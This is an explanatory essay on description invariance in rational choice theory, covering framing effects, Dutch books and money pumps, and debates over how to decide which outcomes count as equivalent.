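# Does exploitation make agents treat equivalent outcomes alike?

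## What does it mean to treat equivalent outcomes alike?

Description invariance is a principle of rational choice theory, which studies what makes choices consistent. An agent satisfies the principle if it values a thing the same under every description. "Cicero" and "Tully" name the same Roman orator, so a person who knows this and admires Cicero's speeches should admire Tully's just as much. Philosophers and economists also call the principle extensionality, and many of them regard it as plain good sense. Some also argue that we should expect capable agents to satisfy it, because an agent that values the same thing at two different amounts will lose money to anyone who notices.

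Some definitions are needed first. An outcome is what the agent ends up with, as opposed to the words or form in which someone presents it. Two descriptions are equivalent if they pick out the same outcome in every case that can arise. Coinciding today is too little: "the red envelope" and "the envelope with the cheque in it" may happen to be one envelope, but somebody could have put the cheque elsewhere. Write v(d) for the value an agent puts on an outcome when it meets that outcome under description d. Description invariance is then the condition

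if d and d′ denote the same outcome, v(d) = v(d′).

A framing effect is a change in choice or valuation caused by a change in description alone. The valuation gap is the distance between v(d) and v(d′).

In an election with exactly two candidates, a challenger and an incumbent, one of whom must win, a contract that pays 100 if the challenger wins always pays the same as one that pays 100 if the incumbent loses. An agent might still value the "challenger wins" contract at 55 and the "incumbent loses" contract at 45. Either value could be a fair estimate of the challenger's chances, but assigning both values lets a trader collect the difference of 10.

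Theorists have seldom stated the invariance condition explicitly. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), rank the assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, by how hard they are to reject. Many theorists have given up cancellation, the rule that an agent should ignore any state of the world in which its options yield the same result. Some have given up transitivity. Tversky and Kahneman place invariance at the top, along with dominance, the rule that an agent should take an option that is better in one state and no worse in any other. They add that most models assume invariance without stating it, because a theorist who represents options as random variables already treats two descriptions of the same variable as one object. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, quote the economist Kenneth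 Arrow, who thought the requirement "so elemental that we hardly notice it".

### Two requirements that are easy to confuse with it

Transitivity concerns how an agent ranks different things: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. The election agent has transitive preferences because it assigns a number to each contract as worded and ranks the contracts by those numbers. An agent can also fail in the opposite way, with intransitive preferences that don't depend on descriptions, if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A however they are described.

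An agent satisfies procedure invariance if it ranks two things the same way however its preference is elicited, whether by choosing between them or by naming a price for each. Gold and List recount the best-known failure, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. Subjects considered two gambles, each worth $1.40 on average. One offered an 80% chance to win $2 and a 20% chance to lose $1. The other offered a 20% chance to win $9 and an 80% chance to lose 50 cents. Subjects tended to choose the safer gamble but ask a higher price for the long shot. When the experimenters repeated the exercise in a casino, 81% of the players who chose the safer gamble in such pairs priced the other one higher. Gold and List call this a framing effect even though the description of the gambles didn't change, because they think the same lapse in reasoning causes both kinds of failure. The term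 more commonly refers only to the effects of changing a description.

### The disease problem

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) is the standard demonstration that people violate description invariance. Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia answered short classroom questionnaires that asked them to imagine the United States preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs to fight it. One group of 152 read the programs described by how many lives they would save, while another group of 155 read the same cover story with the programs described by how many people would die.

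| Group | Program | What the students read | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152) | A | "200 people will be saved" | 72% |
| Lives saved (152) | B | a 1/3 chance of saving all 600, a 2/3 chance of saving no one | 28% |
| Deaths (155) | C | "400 people will die" | 22% |
| Deaths (155) | D | a 1/3 chance of no deaths, a 2/3 chance of 600 deaths | 78% |

Program A saves 200 of 600 people and program C lets 400 die, so they are the same program. B and D, the two gambles, are also the same. Yet most students chose the sure option when the programs were described in terms of lives saved, and the gamble when they were described in terms of deaths. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

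As Gold and List point out, each student saw only one version, so no individual student contradicted himself. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students (72% minus 22%) would have taken the sure program under one wording and refused it under the other. The effect is large, but the choices were hypothetical and had no prices attached, so it establishes the inconsistency but not that anyone could make money from it. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that such reversals need not be irrational, because looking for other ways to frame a problem takes effort that may not be worthwhile.

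They explain the effect with prospect theory, in which people treat outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, then avoid risk among gains and seek it among losses. Readers who see "saved" tend to start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains, while readers who see "die" tend to start from zero deaths and count deaths as losses. In the 1986 paper, Tversky and Kahneman describe two ways to escape the effect, though people do neither reliably. One is to translate every problem into a single standard form before valuing anything, much as people see a white plate as round and white from any angle and in dim light. The other is to value outcomes and probabilities in strict proportion. All four programs leave 200 survivors on average, so someone who did this would be indifferent in both versions.

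### How someone can accept all the facts and still answer both ways

Prospect theory describes the pattern, and Gold and List ask which rule of logic a person must break to produce it. In their model, an agent considers background propositions one at a time before reaching a target proposition, such as "the sure program is better than the gamble". The agent has an initial disposition on each proposition, which is the verdict it would give if it considered that proposition alone. Its decision path is the order in which it considers the propositions. At each step, if the propositions it has already accepted imply the new one or its negation, the agent accepts whichever they imply, even against its disposition. Otherwise, it follows its disposition.

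Suppose the agent holds two principles that both sound decent: it is not worth risking that nobody is saved, and it is unacceptable to consign people to certain death. It also knows that the sure program will certainly save some people and let others die, while the gamble might save nobody and might lose nobody. When the options are described in terms of lives saved, the agent recalls the facts about saving, then the principle about saving, and stops once it concludes that the sure program is better. When they are described in terms of deaths, it recalls the facts and principle about deaths instead, and concludes that the gamble is better.

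This agent never accepts a proposition together with its negation. But its dispositions are what Gold and List call implicitly inconsistent, meaning that one consistent set of propositions it accepts entails the target proposition and another consistent set entails the target's negation. They show that the agent's answer can depend on its path if and only if its dispositions are implicitly inconsistent about the target. This is the logical condition for a framing effect. The empirical condition is that two presentations actually send the agent down the two paths, which Gold and List say needs more research. The model proves that framing effects could arise this way, but it is weaker evidence that they do. It does explain why an agent would find it hard to eliminate framing effects in its own judgments. The agent can check for outright contradictions and find none, because finding an implicit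 one requires working out what all its commitments jointly entail.

*The Logic of Framing Effects* (Berto and Özgün, 2023) gives a later formal account, based instead on the difference between beliefs active in working memory and beliefs inactive in long-term memory. An agent may hold a belief that would correct its mistake but not be using that belief.

### Three agents behind the same two prices

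Gold and List treat A and C as a single program from the outset, so their agent never has to discover that the two wordings match. Other agents do have to discover it. An observer can't easily tell the two kinds of agent apart, since in the election case, for example, the observer sees only 55 and 45.

Perhaps the agent knows that the incumbent loses exactly when the challenger wins, and quotes the two prices anyway. Such people seem to exist. Gold and List cite an experiment on preference reversals in which some subjects stuck to their choices after the experimenters pointed out the inconsistency. Bermúdez goes further in *Against extensionality* and defends some framing effects as rational. Lau replies in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle* that these effects can be rational without violating extensionality if the frame counts as part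 of what the agent chooses. That changes what counts as the same outcome, which is a separate question.

Alternatively, the agent may never have connected the two contracts. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) formally models the objects of choice as pieces of language, and nothing forces a decision maker to treat two sentences with the same meaning as equivalent. In its example of a choice between surgery and radiation for cancer, "90 of 100 patients live" and "10 of 100 patients die" are separate items, and the agent links them only if it recognises the link as a truth about the world. An election agent of this kind attaches 55 to one sentence and 45 to another.

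Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, shows that not knowing two descriptions pick out the same thing does not always excuse rating them differently. A customer tries on a yellow dress without knowing that Givenchy made it, and later rates the fit of "the Givenchy one" higher than the fit of "the yellow one". She has worn the dress, and the label has no bearing on how it fits, so Fisher calls the difference in her ratings snobbery. By contrast, a history student admires Cicero's speeches against Catiline but is unmoved by Tully's legal defences, because he believes that Cicero and Tully were two men with separate bodies of work. His ratings are reasonable given that belief.

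The remaining case is the student, who thinks the descriptions differ. Fisher revises the principle to allow for this. An agent should value an object equally under alternative descriptions unless three conditions hold: it does not know that the descriptions refer to the same object, it thinks they may refer to different objects with different properties, and those properties, if real, would justify valuing the objects differently. The customer does not meet the last condition, so the exception does not apply. For Fisher, whether an agent violates the principle also depends on how it interprets the descriptions at the time. For example, people rate a basketball player higher when they read that he made 40% of his shots than when they read that he missed 60%. If they take these figures to mean "at least 40%" and "at least 60%", they are rating two different possible players, and their ratings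 are consistent. Fisher presents this as a hypothesis with some support, and cites experiments in which such readings cannot explain all of the effect. She adds a parallel exception for agents who think that the context may differ, since a speaker's choice of words can carry information.

Under Fisher's test, only some mistakes excuse a given gap in prices. In the election example, suspecting that a third candidate could win would not excuse the agent's gap. If a third candidate could win, "incumbent loses" would pay in every case where "challenger wins" pays, and in some others, so it should be worth at least 55. The agent quotes 45. To justify the lower price, it would need a more unusual belief, for instance that an incumbent who withdraws before the vote does not count as having lost.

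To find out which agent it is, one could try showing it both descriptions and asking. Tversky and Kahneman propose roughly this test: if a person would on reflection regard two versions as the same problem, the versions should lead to the same choice even without reflection. Several studies that Fisher cites found that people typically stop giving different answers once they have considered both frames. She objects that seeing the frames side by side may change how people read them, so agreement afterwards does not prove that they were inconsistent before. Her objection seems right as a point about blame, but it matters much less to someone who wants to trade. The history student, for example, is rational by Fisher's standard and would still pay more for a volume of Cicero than for the same volume with Tully on the spine.

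### The argument from exploitation

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to its starting position but with less money. Gustafsson uses money pumps in *Money-Pump Arguments* to defend the axioms of expected utility theory. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. Arbitrage is a riskless profit made by buying and selling equivalent claims at different prices.

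With an adversary, meaning anyone who looks for valuation gaps and trades to profit from them, the argument goes like this:

1. If an agent values one outcome differently under two equivalent descriptions, an adversary could exploit the gap and leave the agent with a sure loss.
2. Where such a gap exists, some adversary will find it and exploit it.
3. The losses will either change the agent, which learns to close the gap, or remove it, as it runs out of money or gives way to competitors.
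4. So the capable agents that remain will value equivalent descriptions equally.

Step 1 is about what is possible, and we can work through it on paper. Steps 2 and 3 are claims about what happens in actual markets, minds and institutions, and they could be true in some places but not others. None of the steps depends on calling the agent irrational, which is an advantage because the argument avoids the dispute over the student and the customer.

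Versions of this argument are old. Tversky and Kahneman list the reasons economists gave for using a theory of ideal choice to predict real behaviour: people learn when they have incentives and experience, competition favours the rational, and a rational minority can sometimes impose its prices on a whole market. They accept that learning and selection happen, but not that either can be taken for granted, and they argue that anyone who claims the market will correct errors should have to name a plausible mechanism.

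## How can someone profit from an agent that values one outcome at two prices?

Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge, sketched the exploit in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", where he argued that a person's degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability. If someone's beliefs broke those laws, he wrote, the person's choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him", which Ramsey thought absurd. A "cunning better" could then make what philosophers now call a Dutch book against that person.

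Ramsey made the remark in passing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* reports considerable confusion about what he meant to show by it. The order of his sentences is a clue. He first calls the dependence on form absurd, and then mentions the bets as something that could happen to such a person. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, reads the passage this way and credits the reading to Brian Skyrms. If they are right, the person has made a mistake before anyone offers him a bet, because he values the same option differently under different descriptions.

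Armendt shows how breaking a law of probability can amount to pricing one thing twice. Suppose a Green and a Liberal are two of several candidates for a seat. An agent's price is 30 for a bet that returns 100 if the Green wins, 30 for the same bet on the Liberal, and 70 for a single bet that returns 100 if either of them wins. Only one candidate can win, so the pair of bets always returns the same amount as the single bet, yet the agent prices the pair at 60 and the single bet at 70. A bettor can sell the agent the single bet for 70, buy the pair from it for 60 and keep 10.

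### Two contracts on one event

The election agent from the previous section makes the same mistake more directly by valuing "challenger wins" at 55 and "incumbent loses" at 45. An adversary sells it the "challenger wins" contract for 55 and buys the "incumbent loses" contract from it for 45. The agent doesn't need to already own the second contract, because selling it means promising to pay 100 if the incumbent loses.

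| What the agent did | If the challenger wins | If the incumbent wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bought "challenger wins" for 55 | +45 | −55 |
| Sold "incumbent loses" for 45 | −55 | +45 |
| Total | −10 | −10 |

If the challenger wins, the agent collects 100 on one contract and owes 100 on the other. If the incumbent wins, nobody owes anything. Either way the payouts cancel, so the adversary keeps the difference between the two prices, v(d) − v(d′), on every pair, minus trading costs.

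At prices of exactly 55 and 45, the agent is indifferent to each trade. The adversary can give up a little profit to make the trades attractive, for example by selling at 54 and buying back at 46. The agent thinks it gains 1 on each trade, but it ends up 8 worse off.

Textbook Dutch books usually look a little different. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, an agent has a degree of belief of 0.51 in both a statement and its negation. It pays $1.02 for a pair of bets, exactly one of which will pay $1, and loses two cents. The election book has the same structure. The agent that sold "incumbent loses" for 45 gains 45 if the incumbent wins and loses 55 otherwise, just as if it had paid 55 for a contract on the incumbent winning. In effect, the agent has paid 110 for a certain 100.

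The two contracts are the same for this trade because the election result triggers payment on both or neither, whatever the agent believes. An agent that never noticed that the two sentences are equivalent loses 10, and so does one that knows they are and quotes both prices anyway. The adversary needs to know the agent's two prices and the settlement terms, but doesn't need to predict who will win.

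This is broader than the kind of exploitation philosophers usually consider. Gustafsson requires that the exploiter use only information the agent could know, because losing to someone better informed doesn't necessarily show irrationality. That restriction makes sense in an argument about who is irrational, but there is no reason to adopt it in an argument about the pressure exploitation puts on agents, since they lose money to better-informed traders too.

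### Getting back to the start

A contract pays out once and is gone. Physical goods stay in the agent's hands, which makes the exploit harder to repeat.

The history student doesn't know that Cicero and Tully were one man. Suppose he owns a volume of speeches with "Tully" on the cover, which he values at 45, and would value the same volume at 55 with "Cicero" on the cover. A dealer buys it for 45, puts a Cicero cover on it and sells it back for 55. The student now has the same book and 10 less in money.

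But the dealer can't do this again with the same book. The student now owns a Cicero, and he won't sell it for less than 55. The dealer could buy it at 45 only if it became a Tully again while the student still owned it. The dealer could offer to change the cover free of charge, but a student who thinks that Cicero and Tully were two men will refuse, since he thinks the change would lower the book's value by 10. The student therefore loses at most 10 for each Tully volume he owns.

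The repeated version works only on an agent that accepts conversion. Suppose a reader knows that the covers go on the same book and lets the dealer swap them for free, but is still swayed by the famous name when naming a price. The dealer sells this reader the Cicero for 55, changes the cover, buys back the Tully for 45 and starts again. After 100 rounds the reader has lost 1,000. These attitudes are an odd combination, because at the reader's own prices the free swap trades something worth 55 for something worth 45. The swap seems fair to the reader only because, at that moment, they are thinking about the book and not the name.

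So not knowing about the equivalence doesn't protect a trader in contracts from repeated losses, but it does protect the owner of a physical good, unless someone else can relabel the good without the owner's consent.

The best-known money pump gets back to the start by another route. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, describe a Mr. S., whose cynical department head offers him a choice of three jobs:

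- full professor at $5,000
- associate professor at $5,500
- assistant professor at $6,000

Mr. S. prefers being a full professor to being an associate professor because the extra prestige outweighs the slightly lower salary, and he prefers associate to assistant for the same reason. But he prefers assistant to full professor, because the salary difference between those two jobs is large enough to outweigh the prestige. The department head lets him move from assistant to associate for $25, then from associate to full professor for another $25. The department head then offers to make him an assistant professor again, which he prefers, for a third $25. If Mr. S. accepts, he is back in his original job and $75 poorer.

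Mr. S.'s third preference takes him back to the job he left, with the same title and salary, so nobody has to establish that two of the jobs are the same. The reader with the two covers has no third preference to take them back to where they started, so the return has to come from conversion.

The two cases also differ in what is wrong with the agent apart from the money it can lose. Davidson and colleagues mainly object that Mr. S. cannot make a rational choice, since whichever job he picks, he prefers one of the others. Gustafsson doubts that they even meant to show him paying for something he could have kept for free, although later writers have used the story this way. The election agent has no such difficulty in choosing, because its preferences are transitive, and without an adversary they may never cause it trouble.

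### What the agent has to go along with

The agent must be willing to trade at its valuations. In the betting scenario that Armendt describes, the agent announces the odds it considers fair and commits itself to accepting bets of any size at those odds. Because the adversary chooses the stakes, even a tiny inconsistency can lead to a large loss. A thousand pairs of election contracts would cost the agent 10,000. Traders rarely make such a commitment. If the agent bought only at 5 below its valuation and sold only at 5 above, it would pay at most 50 for one contract and accept no less than 50 for the other, and the adversary would make nothing.

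The agent must also judge each offer as if it were the only one the agent would ever face, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. If the adversary combined both election trades into one package, the adversary would be asking for 10 in return for nothing.

Armendt discusses at length the related objection that two bets together may be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values. He imagines a traveller who has $2, needs $1 for the bus and would rather take a cab for $6. The traveller would risk $1 on a die coming up six to win the cab fare, or $1 on a five, but not both, because losing both would mean walking home. An agent could defend the Green and Liberal prices in the same way, by saying that 30 is the right price for each bet alone and that 60 was never its price for the pair. It could not defend the election prices this way, because each contract is a single bet and the second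 only restates the first.

Armendt defends a rule about valuations held at a single moment, so he sets aside the point that someone who has made one bet may reasonably price the next one differently. That is a fair reply about consistency, but the order of the offers matters a great deal to whether money changes hands. An agent that reconsiders its price for one contract once it holds the other may never complete the losing pair, nor will an agent that looks ahead or declines to trade.

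The adversary also needs the agent to trade in both directions. An agent that only buys may make a poor bargain by paying 55 for a contract that it would price at 45 under the other name, but it still collects 100 if the challenger wins, so it faces no sure loss. If the agent trades in both directions, its prices don't determine who profits. Someone could buy "challenger wins" from it at 55 and sell it "incumbent loses" at 45, leaving the agent 10 better off whatever happened. The philosopher Alan Hájek turned this observation into a "Czech Book Argument", a parody of the original in which people ought to violate the laws of probability because doing so exposes them to sure gains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also showed that the parody fails if we assume that agents accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones.

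That repair helps the argument about rationality, but it does not supply a counterparty who wants the agent's money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when both sides are trying to maximise their gains, the agent would make a sure profit only if the bettor blundered. Whether the agent gains or loses therefore depends on who is trading with it, and an indifferent or careless counterparty might pay out as often as it collects.

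Finally, the agent has to maintain the gap between its two prices. Davidson and colleagues raise this problem for Mr. S., whose choices happen at different times and might each come from a momentary ranking that is rational. They answer by treating a preference as a disposition that lasts over a period, with particular choices as evidence for it. They would reconsider their verdict if they learned that Mr. S. had changed his mind halfway through. The election agent needs to hold its two prices only long enough for two trades to lose 10. To lose much more than the adversary can take in one sitting, it has to keep quoting the same prices after it has seen its losses.

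### What does the loss prove?

One could object that, with so many conditions to meet, nobody is actually exploited. There may be no cunning bettors, and a bet may never pay off. Even if someone does force a loss on a person, the loss shows little about whether that person is rational.

Armendt replies that these objections apply to the story of exploitation but not to the fault it illustrates. He calls that fault divided-mind inconsistency, which is giving two different choice-guiding evaluations to the same thing at the same time. He thinks the rule against it doesn't rest on the money an agent could lose, and that it would be hard to find anything more basic from which to argue for it. He allows that the inconsistency may be minor, understandable in a complicated situation, or less important than the rewards of keeping it. In a passage that Christensen (1996) quotes in *Dutch-Book Arguments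 Depragmatized*, Skyrms similarly describes the laws of probability as conditions for evaluating bets consistently "no matter how described".

Christensen agrees that the loss is a symptom, but he thinks Armendt and Skyrms are wrong to locate the fault in how the agent values bets. If a being with beliefs but no preferences were more confident of rain than of rain or snow, something would surely be wrong with its beliefs, even though it had no valuations of bets to be inconsistent. He proposes that a belief sanctions certain odds as fair, whether or not the believer would accept a bet at those odds. Someone two-thirds confident of a claim should, other things being equal, regard odds of 2 to 1 on it as fair. If a set of beliefs sanctions odds that would allow a sure loss, and one can work this out without knowing how the world happens to be, then both the odds and the beliefs are defective.

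On Armendt's account, the election agent's fault is that it values one contract in two ways. On Christensen's, assuming that the agent's prices reflect its beliefs, the fault is that it is 55% confident that the challenger will win and 45% confident that the incumbent will lose. The agent has these faults whether or not an adversary appears, which makes both views hard to attack as accounts of rationality.

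It also makes them nearly useless as evidence of pressure. Christensen says that exposure to a Dutch book is no real practical liability, because there are no clever bookies who know his degrees of belief and can compel him to bet. If that holds generally, the argument from exploitation fails at its second step, because nobody collects and so there are no losses to change the agent or remove it. Armendt also concedes that rich rewards may outweigh an inconsistency, so an agent that keeps a profitable one might do very well. Someone could accept everything both of them say about rationality and still expect agents to quote two prices indefinitely. An agent can also be exploited without being irrational. The history student did nothing irrational by Fisher's standard, but the dealer still took 10 from him.

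Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, raises a different doubt. He argues that some agents whose beliefs break the laws of probability are not exploitable even in principle. The usual argument assumes that an agent with a certain degree of belief in A will take either side of a bet on A at the matching price. Hedden thinks we should work out which bets the agent will take as we would work out any other choice, by multiplying each possible gain or loss by the agent's confidence that it will happen. Suppose a contract pays 100 if A is true. Its buyer gains 100 minus the price if A is true and loses the price if A is false, so the break-even price is

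100 × P(A) / (P(A) + P(not A)).

This equals 100 × P(A) only when the agent's confidences in A and not-A add up to 1. Otherwise, the agent's prices don't match its beliefs, and the prices can be coherent even though the beliefs are not.

His example has three possible worlds. The agent is 0.7 confident of being in world 1, and it gives no credence to world 2, to world 3 or to "2 or 3". But it is 0.8 confident of "1 or 2", 0.8 confident of "1 or 3" and only 0.9 confident of being in one of the three, although that is certain. These numbers break two laws of probability. Still, the agent has some confidence in every claim that is true in world 1 and none in the denial of any such claim. It will therefore refuse any bet that loses money in world 1, because it has some confidence that it would lose the bet and none that it would win. A Dutch book has to lose money in every world, including world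 1, so no set of bets that the agent would accept can be a Dutch book.

However, Hedden shows that an agent with one kind of incoherent belief, negative degrees of belief, is always exploitable. He also considers the reply that a degree of belief is simply a betting price, which would make the usual argument succeed. He rejects this reply because betting is only one kind of behaviour, and he sees no reason to give it a separate rule.

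The election agent is not one of Hedden's exceptions, because its prices for the two contracts differ. He treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds, so for him "challenger wins" and "incumbent loses" are one proposition and can't have two degrees of belief. But we can still apply his formula to the two sentences separately. Suppose an agent is 0.55 confident that the challenger will win and 0.45 confident that the challenger won't. It will pay 55 for the first contract. Suppose it is also 0.44 confident that the incumbent will lose and 0.36 confident that the incumbent won't. It will pay 100 × 0.44 / 0.80 for the second contract, which is also 55. The agent has two levels of confidence in one event but only one price, so an adversary can't profit from the difference.

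The three-world agent can still be exploited. The proof covers bets that it weighs against not betting, but sometimes it will have to choose between two things it could own. In a footnote, Hedden observes that someone whose degrees of belief don't add up properly can calculate two expected values for a single act, depending on whether they group possibilities that lead to the same result. This is true of his own agent. Suppose a ticket pays 100 in worlds 1 and 2. The ticket is worth 80 to the agent if it treats "1 or 2" as one possibility, but 70 if it takes the worlds separately. A ticket that pays 110 in world 1 alone is worth 77. An adversary who controls the wording can charge the agent 1 to exchange the 110 ticket for the 100 ticket, then describe the 100 ticket world by world and charge another 1 to exchange it back. The agent ends up with its original ticket and 2 less, and the adversary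 can repeat the trades as a money pump.

The agent can protect itself by always considering the worlds one at a time, a version of the standard form that Tversky and Kahneman recommend. It then trades as a coherent agent would if it were certain of being in world 1. Its beliefs are as incoherent as before, but no one can detect or exploit this through trade. Hedden's result therefore weakens the claim about rationality, which was meant to cover all incoherent beliefs, more than the claim about pressure. An adversary can only trade on the agent's prices, so the most an agent could learn from its losses is to quote one price for each outcome.

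## Who decides which outcomes are equivalent?

An agent can quote one price for each outcome only if something determines what counts as the same outcome. The reader who lost 1,000 to the book dealer cared about the book and not its cover, so each round of trading left the reader back at the start, but 10 poorer. A host who displays books to impress guests with Cicero's name would also pay 55 for the volume in one cover and 45 for it in the other. But the dealer can't run the same scheme on the host, who would never let him replace a Cicero cover with a Tully cover for free.

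A money pump therefore works only if the agent itself considers its final position equivalent to its starting one. Gustafsson builds this requirement into his definition of a final outcome as "a description of the world that captures everything that the agent cares about". He treats money the same way, writing in a footnote that an agent that doesn't prefer having more money can freely lose some without being irrational.

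This definition creates a problem for description invariance, because whether an agent violates it depends on what the agent cares about. Each option can be written as a pair, (book, cover). The reader cares only about the book, so (book, Cicero) and (book, Tully) are the same final outcome, and the prices of 55 and 45 leave a valuation gap of 10. The host also cares about the cover, so the pairs are two final outcomes with one price each, and there is no gap.

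The same reasoning works for mere words, even though the host can't take them home like a cover. If an agent cares whether the seller called the book a Cicero, then buying it under that name and buying it under the other name are different outcomes for that agent. An agent that sets a different price for each is therefore not assigning two values to the same outcome.

### Does this make every agent consistent?

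An online essay, *On Money-Pump Arguments*, gives an example of how an agent could use this defence. A traveller pays 1 to move from city A to city B, pays again to move back, and repeats this, perhaps a thousand times. The traveller may want the journeys and not much mind which city they end in, even though the trades look like a textbook money pump. According to the essay, a scheme exploits an agent only if the options on offer correspond to the things the agent values. One could reply that a clever enough exploiter would find out what those things are. The essay answers that the agent may still interpret the whole sequence of trades as worthwhile, and that if the exploiter also controls the interpretation, the agent's loss is unsurprising.

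So far, a defender of the agent could go much further and define an outcome as the entire history of the world, with a value of 1 for the history that actually happens and 0 for every other. Every choice the agent made then led to the best available outcome, however chaotic the choices look. Even without whole histories, an agent that has paid to go in a circle returns slightly older and remembers the trip, so it is never in exactly the same situation twice.

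Gustafsson considers a version of this move in which an agent might accept a job at a slightly lower salary in general, but not when it knows that it could have kept the same job at full salary. By counting "the lower salary when I could have had the higher one" as a separate outcome, the agent can refuse the trade that would cost it money and keep its circular preferences. He accepts that if agents may divide outcomes as finely as they like, any sequence of choices is compatible with being rational. He cites several earlier writers on this point, including Davidson and colleagues.

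This would make the exploitation argument's conclusion, that capable agents will value equivalent descriptions equally, trivially true. It would hold for every agent, however confused, so we couldn't use it to predict what any of them will do.

### A rule for counting outcomes

According to Gustafsson, the philosopher John Broome proposed that we should distinguish two outcomes if and only if it is rationally permissible to prefer one to the other. Under this rule, an agent can't escape a charge of inconsistency by pointing to a difference that nobody could reasonably care about.

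Gustafsson thinks Broome's rule treats too many outcomes as the same. Some outcomes may be so unlike each other that an agent should neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them. Broome's rule would count these as a single outcome, because no preference between them is permissible. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. He also argues that rationality requires indifference between a lower salary and the same lower salary when a higher one was available, which makes them the same outcome and closes the loophole.

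Requirements of indifference face a puzzle as a way to decide which outcomes are equivalent. Suppose a coffee drinker who cares only about taste can't tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but can tell one from three. If the drinker must be indifferent whenever they taste no difference, one lump is the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, yet one isn't the same as three. Gustafsson replies that the drinker can notice a difference between one lump and two indirectly, by comparing each with three, because one lump tastes different from three and two lumps don't.

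The rule can also be applied to descriptions. Suppose a shopper would pay $6 for a pack of ground beef labeled "85% lean" but $5 for the same pack labeled "15% fat". If any distinction is allowed, she can explain away the inconsistency by saying that she cares about eating beef that someone has called lean. Broome would ask whether that preference is reasonable. If she is going to throw the label away and eat the meat, it is hard to see why she should care what the label said, so there is one outcome and she has a valuation gap of $1. If she runs a burger stall where customers can see the pack, there are two outcomes, because the "lean" label may bring in more money.

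Those verdicts are sensible, and they keep the principle from becoming empty. But they rest on a judgement about which preferences are reasonable, and people will sometimes disagree about that. A diner might insist that beef tastes better to her when she thinks of it as lean. If so, the label affects how much she enjoys her dinner, and we would need to decide whether that is a good enough reason to treat the outcomes as different.

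A more serious problem is that, when Gustafsson's rule is used to defend description invariance, the premises and the conclusion are nearly the same. In his defence of transitivity, he derives a claim about the structure of an agent's preferences from claims about which particular things it must be indifferent between. But if "the same outcome" means "things between which rationality requires indifference", description invariance only requires the shopper to be indifferent wherever rationality requires her to be. That is true whether or not she can be money-pumped. The loss of $1 can count against her only if someone first shows on other grounds that she shouldn't care about the label.

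### When the wording is evidence

One good reason to care about a label is that it can carry information. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, distinguish two kinds of equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each implies the other. They are information equivalent if a listener learns nothing relevant to the choice from hearing one instead of the other. "85% lean" and "15% fat" are logically equivalent, but a speaker's choice between them often depends on something the speaker knows or thinks.

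Sher and McKenzie tested this in 2006 with cups of water. Each participant started with a full cup and an empty one, poured water from one to the other until both held the same amount, and was asked to put either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" on the edge of the table. Participants who heard "half-empty" were more likely to choose the cup that had started full. In another experiment, participants who had read about an impressive research team were more likely to describe its record by its successes than participants who had read about a poor one. So a manager who gives a bigger budget to a team with "30 successes in 50 projects" than to one with "20 failures in 50" may be correctly inferring the speaker's opinion of the team.

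The best evidence that the information carried by wording causes framing effects, rather than merely accompanying them, comes from a 2017 study by Leong and colleagues, which McKenzie and colleagues describe. People read that a basketball player had "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots, then guessed how a typical player would do. Those who read "made" tended to guess lower. The researchers then showed other people the player's full record, 40% made and 60% missed, along with one of these guesses as background. This group still valued the player more highly when the guess came from someone who had read "made", so the inference was enough to reproduce the framing effect. People who knew a lot about basketball, and so presumably had less need to guess the average, also showed a much smaller effect when they read the one-sided versions.

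The explanation doesn't extend easily to the disease problem. There, both programs are described in terms of lives saved or both in terms of deaths, so the speaker's choice of words would have to hint that one program is better. McKenzie and colleagues say that nobody has established this. But there are other reasons to doubt that the two versions are equivalent. Kühberger pointed out in 1995 that "200 people will be saved" doesn't say what happens to the other 400, while the description of the gamble is complete. When he added the missing outcome, the effect disappeared. In *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, Mandel (2022) concludes more generally that when the frames in an experiment aren't equivalent, the results support no conclusion about framing effects or human rationality.

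That is a strong point against the experiments, but it gives the shopper little protection. The information in a label can justify rating beef differently when she hears "lean" on one occasion and "fat" on another. It can't justify two prices for one pack with both labels on it, because she then has the information from both. Labels are also informative only because speakers usually choose their words for ordinary reasons. A seller who knows that "lean" adds $1 to the price will call everything lean. Like the history student, the shopper could be quite reasonable in still treating the word as a sign of unusually lean beef, but she would pay extra for information it no longer provides.

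McKenzie and colleagues accept a related limit, that two choices can each be defensible alone but bad in combination. In a 1984 study, Kahneman and Tversky designed two problems in which choosing the sure gain in one and the gamble over losses in the other gave a slightly worse combined result than the opposite choices. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that such combinations often occur outside the laboratory, but an adversary would have a motive to create them.

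### Asking the agent

Kahneman and Tversky eventually decided that the person choosing should judge whether two problems are equivalent. Kahneman wrote, in a passage quoted by McKenzie and colleagues, that "it is the decision maker who should determine" whether the problems differ enough to justify different choices. He and Tversky expected people to want consistent answers, but they reported no data on this.

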